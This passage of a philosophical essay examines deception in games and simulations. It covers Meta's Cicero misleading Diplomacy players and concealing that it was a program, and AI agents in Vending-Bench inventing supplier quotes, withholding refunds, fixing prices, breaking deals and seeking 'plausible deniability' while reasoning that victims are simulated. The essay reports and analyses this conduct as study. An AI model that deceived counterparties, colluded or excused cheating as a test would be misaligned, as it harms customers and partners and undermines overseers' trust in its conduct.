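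Leong had taken the event for "just a game". He compared the solemn wording of the first email to the flavour text in role-playing games, and he assumed that with 270 codes in circulation somebody would almost certainly use one. Oliver Habryka, one of the administrators, replied that the tradition was partly meant to be fun but wasn't just a game. He really cared whether people could coordinate to keep the site up. Neel Nanda also received a code and considered pressing the button for entertainment, until he read the previous year's comments and saw how seriously people took it. Another member had expected dozens of people to press it before he even saw the email.

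Even if Leong was right that it was a game, he hadn't necessarily agreed to this kind of trick. The friend lied to him about the rules, and someone who is happy to be deceived about other players' plans still needs to know what the button does. The friend had no code, so he wasn't a player as the organisers understood the game. Leong admits that he noticed the message came from a different account from the first one and trusted it anyway. That was careless, but it didn't waive his claim against being deceived.

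If Leong had pressed the button for fun, his sincere belief that it was a game wouldn't have bound the people who thought it was a serious ritual. Nor could the organisers sign him up for a serious ritual just by emailing him. He complained that he "didn't actually choose to play". A commenter agreed that the administrators couldn't decide on their own that he was now playing a game with his reputation, but said he could have ignored the email. Leong answered that he could do so only until the second message arrived. His friend's lie had made him believe that the site might go down if he did nothing, so ignoring the email no longer seemed a safe way to decline.

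In 2021 the organisers again sent out codes without asking first, this time to 200 people on two forums. Ruby, who ran the event, concedes in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) that this involved people without their consent. Anyone who used a code, or even talked about using it, risked social consequences that could affect their job prospects. People who objected to the ritual had no good option, because doing nothing looked like cooperation and pressing the button would get them into trouble. Ruby also thinks that someone who didn't know the tradition could have read the letter as an invitation to a murder mystery. They might press the button as a joke and find out only later that they could lose a job over it.

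### People with a stake in someone else's game

People who only read LessWrong had joined neither a game nor a ritual. In the comments on Leong's post, Pace estimated that about 2,000 people visited the front page each day and that half of them might pay $1 to $10 to keep it from going down, which would put the loss between $1,000 and $10,000. Another member thought this was far too high and said he hadn't noticed the page was missing. Habryka thought it was fair to put the front page at risk because its loss would mostly affect people taking part. He wouldn't have risked the whole site, since strangers follow links to its articles.

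Nobody deceived these readers, although they lost something because of a lie to Leong. The case is more complicated when an outsider also hears the lie and believes it. Suppose a friend has put up a poker player's £500 stake in return for half of whatever the player ends up with, and a spectator is betting on who will win. The player is wide awake, but she tells her opponents that she is exhausted and can't concentrate, hoping that they will bet carelessly. The spectator overhears her and bets £50 against her.

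The spectator has no grounds for complaint. The poker player wasn't trying to make him believe anything, so she didn't deceive him, and he knew that poker players mislead each other. If he bet based on what she said about herself at the table, he took that risk.

Her backer also knows what poker players are like, but he relies on her to be honest with him about the money they share. Suppose he believes she is exhausted and decides to sell his half for £200. If she knows this, she should take him aside and tell him the truth, or at least ask him to wait until the game is over. If she buys his half herself, she has cheated him, because he never agreed to let her buy him out cheaply by saying the things her opponents let her say to win their chips.

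### Telling the truth afterwards

GoDaddy told its staff the truth after two days. This stopped them from making plans with money they weren't going to get, which was worth doing. But correcting a false belief is different from getting permission, as Um points out about experiments.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees outside one training group weren't specifically told which emails were simulated. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* sent everyone an explanation at the end and gave them 60 days to opt out. That gave people a real choice about whether to remain in the study, but only after they had received the fake emails.

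GoDaddy could have gone further and paid the bonus, which would have cost $3.25 million if there were 5,000 recipients. The offer would then have been true, and few people would have stayed angry for long, but the recipients still wouldn't have agreed to the test.

The obvious objection to consent after the fact is that it comes too late. The philosopher Eric Chwang, who defends such consent, quotes VanDeVeer's remark that it is "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could give up an earlier right. VanDeVeer wonders whether it would require causes to work backwards in time. Chwang also warns against treating such consent as a kind of gratitude. One reason to agree is that a patient may be glad a surgeon ignored his refusal and saved his life, yet still think she had no right to do it.

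VanDeVeer's puzzle may be less serious than it seems. A later event can settle what was true of an earlier one without changing the past. For example, whether a novel is its author's last depends on whether she writes another. Perhaps some of our rights also depend on later events, so that friends may deceive us in small ways as long as we accept it once we know.

A surprise party is the best case for this view. On Wednesday a woman's friends tell her they are all busy on Saturday. They know her well, they can't ask her without spoiling the surprise, and they mean to tell her the truth in three days. If she is delighted and says of course she doesn't mind, it seems pedantic to insist that they wronged her on Wednesday.

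But suppose that on Friday she has to fly abroad to look after her father, and nobody ever tells her about the party. It would be strange if her friends had wronged her just because she never got the chance to approve. A better explanation is that they were justified on Wednesday because they had good reason to think she would agree. The philosopher David Enoch discusses a similar idea using the example of a man about to step onto an unstable bridge. Someone who sees the danger can't explain it in time, perhaps because they don't share a language, so she holds him back. He hasn't consented, but perhaps she may hold him back because he would have consented if he had understood. If that is also what justifies the party, the guest's delight on Saturday confirms that her friends were right about her but doesn't give them permission.

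This explanation also protects people better. If it were always enough to get permission later, a deceiver could lie first and hope to get it. GoDaddy had little reason to expect that its staff would be happy about the bonus email. It wouldn't have learned much by asking them afterwards either, since employees have a good reason to tell their employer that they don't mind.

Leong was under less pressure. When his friend apologised, Leong said there was no need and that he didn't see why he shouldn't have been fair game. Perhaps he would have agreed to the trick beforehand, or perhaps he was just being generous. Either way, he could let his friend off apologising to him, but he couldn't do so on behalf of the people who had wanted to read the front page.

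## AI players that deceive human opponents

Between August and October 2022, 82 people played online Diplomacy against Cicero, a computer program. Unlike GoDaddy's staff, they knew they were in a game where other players might lie to them, but nobody had told them that one of those players was a program. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team at Meta built Cicero. Over 40 games, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent.

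The researchers say that Cicero did this while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. Judging that claim requires knowing how the program connected its words to its moves.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero consists mainly of a planner, which picks moves, and a language model, which writes messages. The planner first predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It assumes they will act partly as people in their position usually do and partly in their own interest. It then picks orders for Cicero that should do well against those predictions, and identifies orders from the message's recipient that would help Cicero. The researchers call these two sets of orders an intent. The language model, trained on nearly 13 million messages from webDiplomacy, turns the intent into a message.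 If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, it might ask Italy for that support.

Cicero's messages were honest in the sense that they were based on the orders it planned to give that turn. In 126 test situations, Diplomacy experts judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan.

Players in the training data sometimes lied. If a player had promised peace and then attacked, pairing the promise with the attack would have taught the language model to promise peace whenever Cicero was about to attack. So the researchers used another model to label each message with the moves it suggested. They removed from that model's training data the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest, such as those after which somebody was likely to write "you lied to me last turn". The language model still learned from lies, but each lie was labelled roughly as if the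 speaker had meant it.

This left some gaps. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it didn't have to tell England that the plan had changed. The planner worked out orders only for the current turn. Orders for later turns came from a model that imitated what people usually do, so a promise not to attack London next year wasn't based on a strategic plan.

Even within a turn, Cicero's promises had little influence on its moves. It chose the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

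*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is the share of the score that Cicero expected from those orders, τ(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person who had the same conversations would give them, and λ was 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised England peace and can only keep the promise or attack, and that nine people in ten would keep it. The second term is higher for keeping it by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007, so Cicero would attack if that raised its expected share by even one percentage point. An average player's share is one seventh, or about 14%.

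An honest message from Cicero about a planned attack would have warned the victim. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) compares this to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you will play rock. To avoid giving away its plans, Cicero drafted eight messages and estimated how each would change the recipient's orders and how well its own planned move would then do. If the estimated results differed enough, which the researchers expected about 15 per cent of the time, it discarded the worst three drafts and sent one of the others at random. This tended to remove messages that gave away an attack, though the remaining ones weren't necessarily false.

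### Broken promises

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of the games and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea, then tells England that it will defend him if anyone invades there. Once England believes this, Cicero tells Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues call the deception premeditated because Cicero agreed to the invasion before offering England protection, so it hadn't simply changed its plan.

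Cicero also betrayed players in more ordinary ways. It agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then suggested to Germany that they attack England. When playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Russia's player asked why, and Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

The North Sea example shows that Cicero gave two players incompatible assurances. It is weaker evidence that Cicero planned to trick England, because the language model may just have produced the kind of promise that players often make. Jonathan May, who helped run a later study of Cicero, takes roughly this view. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes him as calling Cicero's talk "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and doesn't reflect what the program is doing. Either way, England relied on a promise that Cicero had no plan to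 keep.

A few transcripts can't show how often this happened, so May and his colleagues ran 24 new games, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. People filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The human players had consented to take part and knew that a computer was playing. They entered their planned moves before negotiating and marked the messages they thought were lies. Software then compared what each player had agreed to do with the orders they gave.

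The software flagged broken commitments in 53 of the 6,960 messages that Cicero sent to people (0.8 per cent), compared with 35 of the 2,276 that people sent to each other (1.5 per cent). These figures are rough, because when the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the flagged messages contained broken commitments, and the software had missed nearly 30 per cent of the actual ones. It also couldn't detect a betrayed alliance if nobody had named a particular move, and Cicero's words were least connected to its plans in those cases. So Cicero probably usually kept its word about the current turn, as Meta's researchers intended, but this doesn't refute what Park and colleagues say about its alliances.

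Judging by the figures, the human players trusted Cicero less than they should have. They thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, against 7.1 per cent of those from other people. Perhaps they mistook nonsense for lies, or distrusted anyone who seemed to be the computer. By their own marking, they also lied to Cicero more, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge. Some may also have felt that lying to a program wronged nobody.

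Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it had most of the seats. Talking may not have helped it much. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. But permission to lie in Diplomacy doesn't depend on whether a player needs to lie to win, since a strong human player could often win without lying too.

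### Whether the players had agreed to face a program

Suppose Cicero, rather than a person, had played France and promised England to leave London alone. The three defences of France seem to work just as well, since they mostly concern what England knew and accepted. England is also no worse off losing London to a program than to a person.

The person playing England agreed to let the other players lie to him, but it is doubtful whether Cicero is a player. Suits's definition requires players to accept the rules in order to make the game possible. Cicero's orders follow the rules of Diplomacy, but it doesn't accept them for that reason, or perhaps for any reason. If the person playing England had known that an opponent might be an AI, it would be a good reply that he wasn't thinking about definitions and simply accepted whatever his opponents might tell him.

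WebDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that they can play against programs in certain kinds of game. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that people in Cicero's games "were not explicitly informed" that they were facing a program. According to the supplement, this was because the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and thought that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In an earlier experiment in which players could not talk to each other, several had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

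The second reason makes the experiment more accurate, but it counts against the claim that the players consented. The woman who unknowingly stored Stalin's skis still consented, but the friend who asked her didn't know they had been Stalin's either. Meta's researchers, however, knew that many players would care about facing a program, and didn't tell them partly for that reason.

Players also have a good reason to care whether an opponent is an AI. Someone deciding whether to believe France may ask whether the person playing France would be embarrassed to get caught lying, or wants an ally in the next game. These questions make little sense if Cicero is playing France. Someone who joined the game to find out whether he can tell when people are lying will have spent part of it judging a program rather than a person.

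I still wouldn't say each of Cicero's false promises wronged the player who heard it, since the players had accepted that promises in the game might be false. Their complaint is against Meta, for changing the game without telling them.

After the experiment, Meta told everyone who had played against Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations. By then they could no longer decline to play. Meta could instead have told the whole league that some games that season would include a program, without saying which. Miller and colleagues' consent form similarly warns people about deception without revealing where it will occur.

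The warning might have spoiled the test of whether Cicero could pass as human. In the 2024 games, where everyone knew a program was playing, people got fairly good at spotting it. By the end, their guesses averaged 0.81 on a scale where 1 means finding every copy of Cicero without wrongly accusing a person. But people were willing to play on those terms, and it would have been fair for Cicero to claim to be human in those games, because the players knew about the program and the researchers had asked them to guess who it was.

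### A message about a girlfriend

During one of the 2022 games, Cicero stopped working for ten minutes. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Players often mention their lives in the messages Meta used to train Cicero. The researchers had blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce invented remarks of this kind, but that did not prevent this one.

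Park and colleagues call the excuse a bald-faced lie. Philosophers generally use that term for a lie that isn't meant to be believed, but this excuse was useful only if the other player believed it.

Cicero's answer is much harder to defend than a false promise. The player had asked a question about the game, why an opponent had gone silent, and the answer had nothing to do with armies or alliances. Like the invented Boy Scout in Maine, it used a made-up detail from life outside the game to seem credible. A man who invented a girlfriend to excuse a ten-minute absence would be telling a fairly harmless fib, but Cicero's answer matters more because it helped to hide that the player was talking to a machine.

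Meta's researchers deliberately let the players go on thinking that all their opponents were people, so they are responsible for that false belief. The message about the girlfriend may have been an accident, since nobody at Meta wrote it and the researchers had tried to prevent messages like it.

### What Meta told the public

Meta advertised Cicero as "using honesty as a tactic". According to Park and colleagues, a Meta researcher said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. People who read such statements aren't playing Diplomacy with Meta, so none of the defences of lying in games applies to the statements.

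"Largely honest" is reasonable if it means that most messages matched Cicero's plan for the turn, though the researchers admit in the same paper that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans. The claim about backstabbing is more misleading. Cicero would attack an ally if this raised its expected score enough, and it discarded messages that would have given the victim a useful warning. The claim is defensible only if "intentionally" means that Cicero didn't promise peace while already planning to attack, and few readers would take it that way. But the researcher may well have believed what he said, in which case he wasn't lying.

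### Whether a machine can lie

The usual definition of lying requires a belief and an intention, and it isn't obvious that Cicero had either. Suppose its planner has chosen to take London, but its message to England promises peace. The promise is a malfunction, because the language model was supposed to write a message that fitted the order to attack, even though having that order stored in the program might suggest that Cicero knows the promise is false. In a test of 1,013 messages from an early version, annotators found 20 that didn't match Cicero's intent, and a filter built to catch such messages stopped about 13 of them. When one got through, Cicero hadn't chosen it for being false, so it was more like a slip of the tongue than a lie.

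Park and colleagues avoid the question of what Cicero believes by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than truth. This definition suits their interest in the risks from AI, since someone who loses money to a program won't care much whether it had beliefs. But it makes it hard to distinguish a program that misleads people on purpose from one whose errors regularly happen to help it.

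A definition by Ward and colleagues does more to separate them. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt it because it can be applied to a program without looking for mental states. A speaker deceives a hearer about a claim if four things are true:

1. The speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision.
2. The hearer accepts the claim.
3. The claim is false.
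4. The speaker doesn't act as though the claim were true.

Whether someone accepts a claim depends on whether they would act differently if it were false, so researchers can test for acceptance by changing the facts and watching what the person does. Suppose Cicero, playing France in the game Diplomacy, tells England that it will stay out of London. The human playing England accepts the claim if he sends his fleet away because of it. If Cicero then orders a fleet into London, it isn't acting as though the claim were true.

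The best evidence that Cicero intentionally caused England's decision is that it compared draft messages by their likely effect on England's orders. If it discarded a draft that revealed the attack and sent a friendly one instead, it plausibly deceived England, even if every word it sent was true. It probably didn't deceive England if the language model merely promised peace by mistake.

Starace and colleagues think that Cicero also deceived people about being human. This claim is less convincing, because the planner evaluated only moves on the board, and none of its plans depended on England believing it was human. The intention to pass Cicero off as human was Meta's.

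None of this shows that Cicero lied, because Ward and colleagues' definition also covers deception by true statements and omissions. If lying requires an assertion, Cicero could lie only if it could answer for the truth of what it said. It gave Russia a reason for the betrayal, but Meta's researchers say that the language model was bad at explaining the reasons behind its moves, so it was probably just saying what players tend to say when accused. A person who could only respond that way wouldn't really be answering for what she had said.

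I think it follows that Cicero deceived people but didn't lie to them. That distinction is little comfort to the people it deceived. If someone turns a signpost to send travellers the wrong way, the travellers have a complaint against that person, even though the signpost didn't lie.

### Newer programs that deceive in games

Starace and colleagues propose sorting research on deceptive AI into four levels, much as laboratories sort research on germs. They score each project from 1 to 4 on how many ethical principles it threatens, how severe, reversible and widespread the harm could be, and whether it could particularly affect vulnerable people. The project's highest score sets its level, so Cicero, which gets a 2 on every scale, is at level 2.

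A program that plays Liar's Poker is classed as level 1, because it deceives only by making bids, which mean nothing outside the game. A language model that plays Werewolf is classed as level 2. In Werewolf, some players are secretly killers and try to talk the others out of suspecting them. The model claims false roles and invents the results of investigations, and the method used to train it could also produce a program that deceives people in an ordinary chat.

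These levels measure the harm the research could lead to, not whether it wronged the participants. The entry on Cicero, for example, calls the opponents consenting players but also notes that nobody explicitly told them about the program. They had consented to a game of Diplomacy, and whether that was enough is disputed.

Starace and colleagues have also built a deceptive character for text-based role-playing games. One program infers what a player wants and believes from what she says and does. It was right about players' motives 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but about their beliefs only 49 per cent of the time. A second program replaces the player's motive with a false one and gives advice that suits the false motive. For example, it might give a player who is hunting for treasure good directions to a battle. Starace and colleagues report that 95.8 per cent of the deception was misdirection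 rather than fabrication.

Anyone who enjoys games with treacherous characters has probably agreed to let a character mislead her about things like treasure. But the program also analyzes the player herself, and Starace and colleagues warn that a character who wins her trust could get her to reveal personal information, which she hasn't agreed to.

Programs can also help people who might be deceived. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cicero's estimates of the score to spot offers that are too good to be true. It calculates three numbers for each offer. Suppose France asks England to send his fleet away and promises to leave London alone. If France keeps her word, England expects 20 per cent of the score by doing as she asks and 15 per cent by following his own plan. The "bait" is the difference, 5 points. If England does as she asks and she takes London, he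 expects only 8 per cent. The "switch" is the drop from 20 to 8, or 12 points. The "edge" is how much better France does by attacking if England has sent the fleet away than if he has followed his own plan.

The researchers gave these numbers to a classifier along with the text of each message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, 80 of which were lies. Ninety-five per cent of the messages it flagged were lies, though this doesn't show how many lies it missed. When they instead asked a small version of the language model Llama to judge the messages, it flagged nearly half of them. Since only 80 were lies, at least five in six of those flags would have been false alarms.

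If everyone at a Diplomacy table had such a detector, the game would be somewhat different but fair. If only England had one and kept it secret, France could reasonably object, because she had agreed to let England's player, not a program, judge her promises.

### Whether a general-purpose model may lie in a game

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. A general-purpose language model might play Diplomacy with someone in the evening and answer her medical questions the next morning, so it matters more whether it can confine any deception to the game. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, including high standards of honesty. It generally ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

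To apply a standard like this to games, one has to distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones. A speaker makes a sincere assertion when she claims in her own voice that something is true. Her assertion is performative when she and her listener both understand that she isn't giving her own view, as when she argues an assigned side in a debate. If someone asks a model to play a pirate and it says it has buried gold on the beach, its assertion is performative.

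A promise in Diplomacy is harder to classify. It looks performative because everyone knows that the players may say anything they like. But France wants England to act on the promise by moving his fleet, whereas the pirate doesn't expect anyone to start digging.

The promise seems performative in that England can't treat it as the model's word of honour, but sincere in that he can still treat it as a clue to what the model plans. The model may try to make that clue convincing. So I think a model may make false promises in Diplomacy as long as everyone at the table knows that they are playing with a model and that it may lie.

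A user can't consent to deception on behalf of the other players. If she asks a model to take her seat in an online game and deceive six people who think they are playing with her, she has agreed to the deception, but they haven't agreed to play against a model. If the person playing England stops the game to ask whether he is talking to a machine, his question is outside the game, and the model should answer it truthfully.

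Anthropic thinks that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. If so, a model trained to lie at Diplomacy might become less honest elsewhere, much as Miller and colleagues feared that researchers could get used to deceiving people.

Starace and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to this. Betley and others trained a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without mentioning that it was insecure. The model then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code. But the people asking for code in those examples hadn't agreed to be deceived, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it learned to deceive only people who had agreed to it.

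## AI agents that lie in simulated businesses

A program that plays Diplomacy is given the rules of the game, but a model that runs a business may have to work out for itself whether the business is real. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests models with a simulated business called Vending-Bench, which gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer customers' complaints. Its score depends only on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version averages the score over five runs and includes suppliers who work against the model. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, so a model has many chances to lie.

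In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests, the instructions to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. In a July 2026 round, each agent knew that its rivals were AIs but not which model it was writing to, because they all used human names.

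This is a lot like Diplomacy, where players also bargain in private and do better with an ally. But Diplomacy players can all read in the rulebook that they may say anything they wish. The Arena has a tool for reporting other agents' unfair behaviour, and at least one model had to guess what would count as unfair.

Researchers at Harvard have run similar tests, some with four agents in a shared market. Eugene Soltes, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the best models could negotiate "like a top-notch M.B.A. student". That comparison doesn't imply that the models are honest, since more than half of the MBA students in Aquino and Becker's simulation lied to their supplier.

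### The results in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 bargained by falsely claiming to be a supplier's exclusive customer and inventing prices from other suppliers. It also lied to customers about paying refunds. In the Arena, it organised a price cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

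Some of these lies are worse than others. An invented price is similar to a lie about a negotiator's limit, since the supplier can still refuse any offer that would lose it money. A false claim of exclusivity is worse, because the supplier can no longer tell which offers those are. Suppose a supplier normally won't sell a case of cola for less than $20 but would accept $17 from a customer who buys from nobody else. If the agent falsely claims to be that customer, the supplier loses $3 on every case compared with not selling at all. The unpaid refund is worse still, because the agent keeps money it owes, which is closer to France's taking the wallet than to her remark about Belgium.

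Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its plans, which suggests that it had recognised the simulation, so Andon Labs wasn't particularly worried by the lies themselves. It was more concerned that companies had moved from training models as helpful assistants to rewarding them for reaching goals.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no case in which Claude Opus 4.8 deceived anyone in the ways that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had. The model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, noted that no rule seemed to forbid coordinating prices, then agreed to do so and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also warned a rival that "Eastport would bleed out first" in a price war.

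Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it paid its suppliers about twice as much. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, quotes the company's partial explanation. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, but left that training out for Opus 4.8 after discovering that it had contributed to dishonesty.

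Honesty alone doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 was poor. Telling the truth may have hurt it when it bargained with suppliers, but an honest shopkeeper can still refuse to wire $9,000 to a stranger. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and kept overcharging for Coke after sales had stopped.

The improvement didn't last. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

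Five runs aren't many. Andon Labs also runs other business simulations internally, and in those Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which could explain part of the gap. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5 still wrote about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

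Claude Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a competitor a deal on prices that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that the model also turned down a cartel in writing while privately planning to match the other agents' prices. Matching them would have cost its customers as much as the cartel would have.

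In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. At the start, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, recapping a TechCrunch report).

A cent was enough because Arena customers almost always buy whatever is cheapest. Suppose the three machines share 300 customers a day. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol alone dropped to $2.14, it could sell to all 300 customers and make $192, provided its machine held enough bottles, and the other two would make nothing.

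Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers and ignored refunds. Sol still finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits Opus 5 with $11,182 against its rivals, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

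The number of broken agreements is a flawed measure of misconduct, partly because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Customers also benefit when a model breaks an agreement to overcharge them. Sol would have gone on charging them $2.15 if it had kept its deal. If Sol wronged anyone, it wronged its partners by proposing a deal that it was going to break almost at once.

### Anthropic's measurements

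TechFeed notes that Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. A model could have the lowest rate and still have broken 11 agreements in one competition. If 1 in 100 of a company's test conversations is a competitive negotiation, a model that lies in half of those and nowhere else has an overall rate of 0.5 per cent. It would look more honest than a model that lies in 1 per cent of all conversations, but it would be a worse choice for running a shop.

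An earlier pair of models also compared differently in general tests and in a simulated business. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* puts that model's rate of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception, close to Mythos Preview's. In Vending-Bench, however, Mythos Preview deceived and tried to control its competitors, while Andon Labs couldn't find Opus 4.8 doing either. Pressure also seems to affect honesty. In September Anthropic reported that, under pressure, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest than Anthropic's other recent models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false. A low average rate of misaligned behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is told to make money and a lie would help.

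### The excuse that it was only a simulation

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* compares lying to a vendor in Vending-Bench with lying to the person playing Italy in Diplomacy. Its author says he would play to win, and that if he ever didn't, he would either not care about the game or have an ulterior motive. He allows that a model might hold back because it genuinely doesn't want to lie. But the person playing Italy is real and can be deceived, so if Opus 4.6 knew that its supplier was simulated, it seems to have had even less reason to worry about lying than a Diplomacy player does.

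But if the suppliers are simulated, so is the money. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If she isn't real, neither are the two dollars the model would save, so keeping them would harm no one but would also be pointless.

A Diplomacy player may lie just to win, so perhaps a model may lie just to score well. But Vending-Bench is supposed to measure how well a model would run a business. If Opus 5 cheats simulated customers but would never cheat real ones, its score is inflated. If it would cheat real customers too, the score is more accurate, but being in a simulation doesn't excuse the cheating.

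In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, described Fable 5's reasoning about a refund for a defective item. He acknowledges that he can't easily tell whether such reasoning shows how the model would treat a real customer or only how it behaves when it believes nobody can suffer.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed three patterns of activity inside Opus 4.8 that are associated with recognising a test, its behaviour got moderately worse. This suggests that, on the whole, suspecting a test made the model behave better, which counts against the assumption that a model which lies in a simulation would be honest outside it. The result doesn't establish how suspecting a test affects behaviour in Vending-Bench, because a model could behave better if it took the test as a sign that somebody is watching, or worse if it took it as a sign that nobody can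 get hurt.

Opus 4.8 sometimes seemed to excuse price-fixing because no real people were involved. At other times it turned down a deal because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it declined unethical actions out of fear of the consequences, and contrasts it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". A model's written reasons may not be what drives its behavior. But if fear of punishment restrained Opus 4.8, it could behave worse in a real business with nobody checking than in a simulation with a reporting tool.

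### Why Fable 5 lied but refused insurance fraud

Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. It also refused to do many other things, some of which seemed more benign to Andon Labs than what it did. These refusals are hard to reconcile with the excuse that it lied because it knew no real people were involved. A simulated insurer can't lose money any more than a simulated supplier can, so if that were the reason, Fable 5 should have been willing to do much more.

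A model that worried about real harm would have been more careful about the cartels than Fable 5 was. If Fable 5 was only fairly sure that its victims were simulated, it might have risked minor wrongs and avoided serious ones, but price-fixing isn't minor. A cartel that adds 50 cents to each of 100 drinks a day costs customers $18,250 over a year, more than many false insurance claims would.

The usual reasons why players permit lies but not theft don't help much either. All the losses end with the simulation, and a supplier can ask to see a rival's quote just as an insurer can investigate a claim. Haggling, unlike insurance fraud, is part of running a vending machine, which might explain the invented quote. It doesn't explain the cartels, since GPT-5.5 refused to join any and still finished ahead of Fable 5.

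Perhaps Fable 5 copied people, who often exaggerate in negotiations and less often cheat their insurers. This would explain the lie to the supplier well but the price-fixing less well, because Fable 5 had itself called price-fixing illegal, and most people who write about it treat it as a crime.

Andon Labs speculates that what matters is how easy a behaviour is to detect. Quiet collusion and mild deception are harder to flag than outright fraud. The phrase "plausible deniability" in Fable 5's reasoning seems to support this. But Fable 5 also wrote "it's technically collusion" in reasoning that Andon Labs could read, which made the collusion easier to detect.

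The suggestion works better as a claim about training than about what Fable 5 was trying to hide. Suppose graders in training penalise every false insurance claim but miss most invented quotes, because a quote takes up one line of a long negotiation. The training will then discourage fraud more than it discourages bluffing. The resulting model may refuse to commit fraud but still bluff, without ever calculating its chances of getting caught.

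Another, simpler difference is that Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit fraud, whereas Fable 5 came up with price-fixing by itself. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may refuse an obvious invitation to commit fraud but still act on a harmful idea of its own in the middle of a negotiation. One could test this by asking Fable 5 outright to invent a quote, and by giving it a chance to profit from a false insurance claim without mentioning that option. If it refused to invent the quote but made the false claim, the asymmetry would have little to do with how bad it considered either act.

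### Who could be wronged

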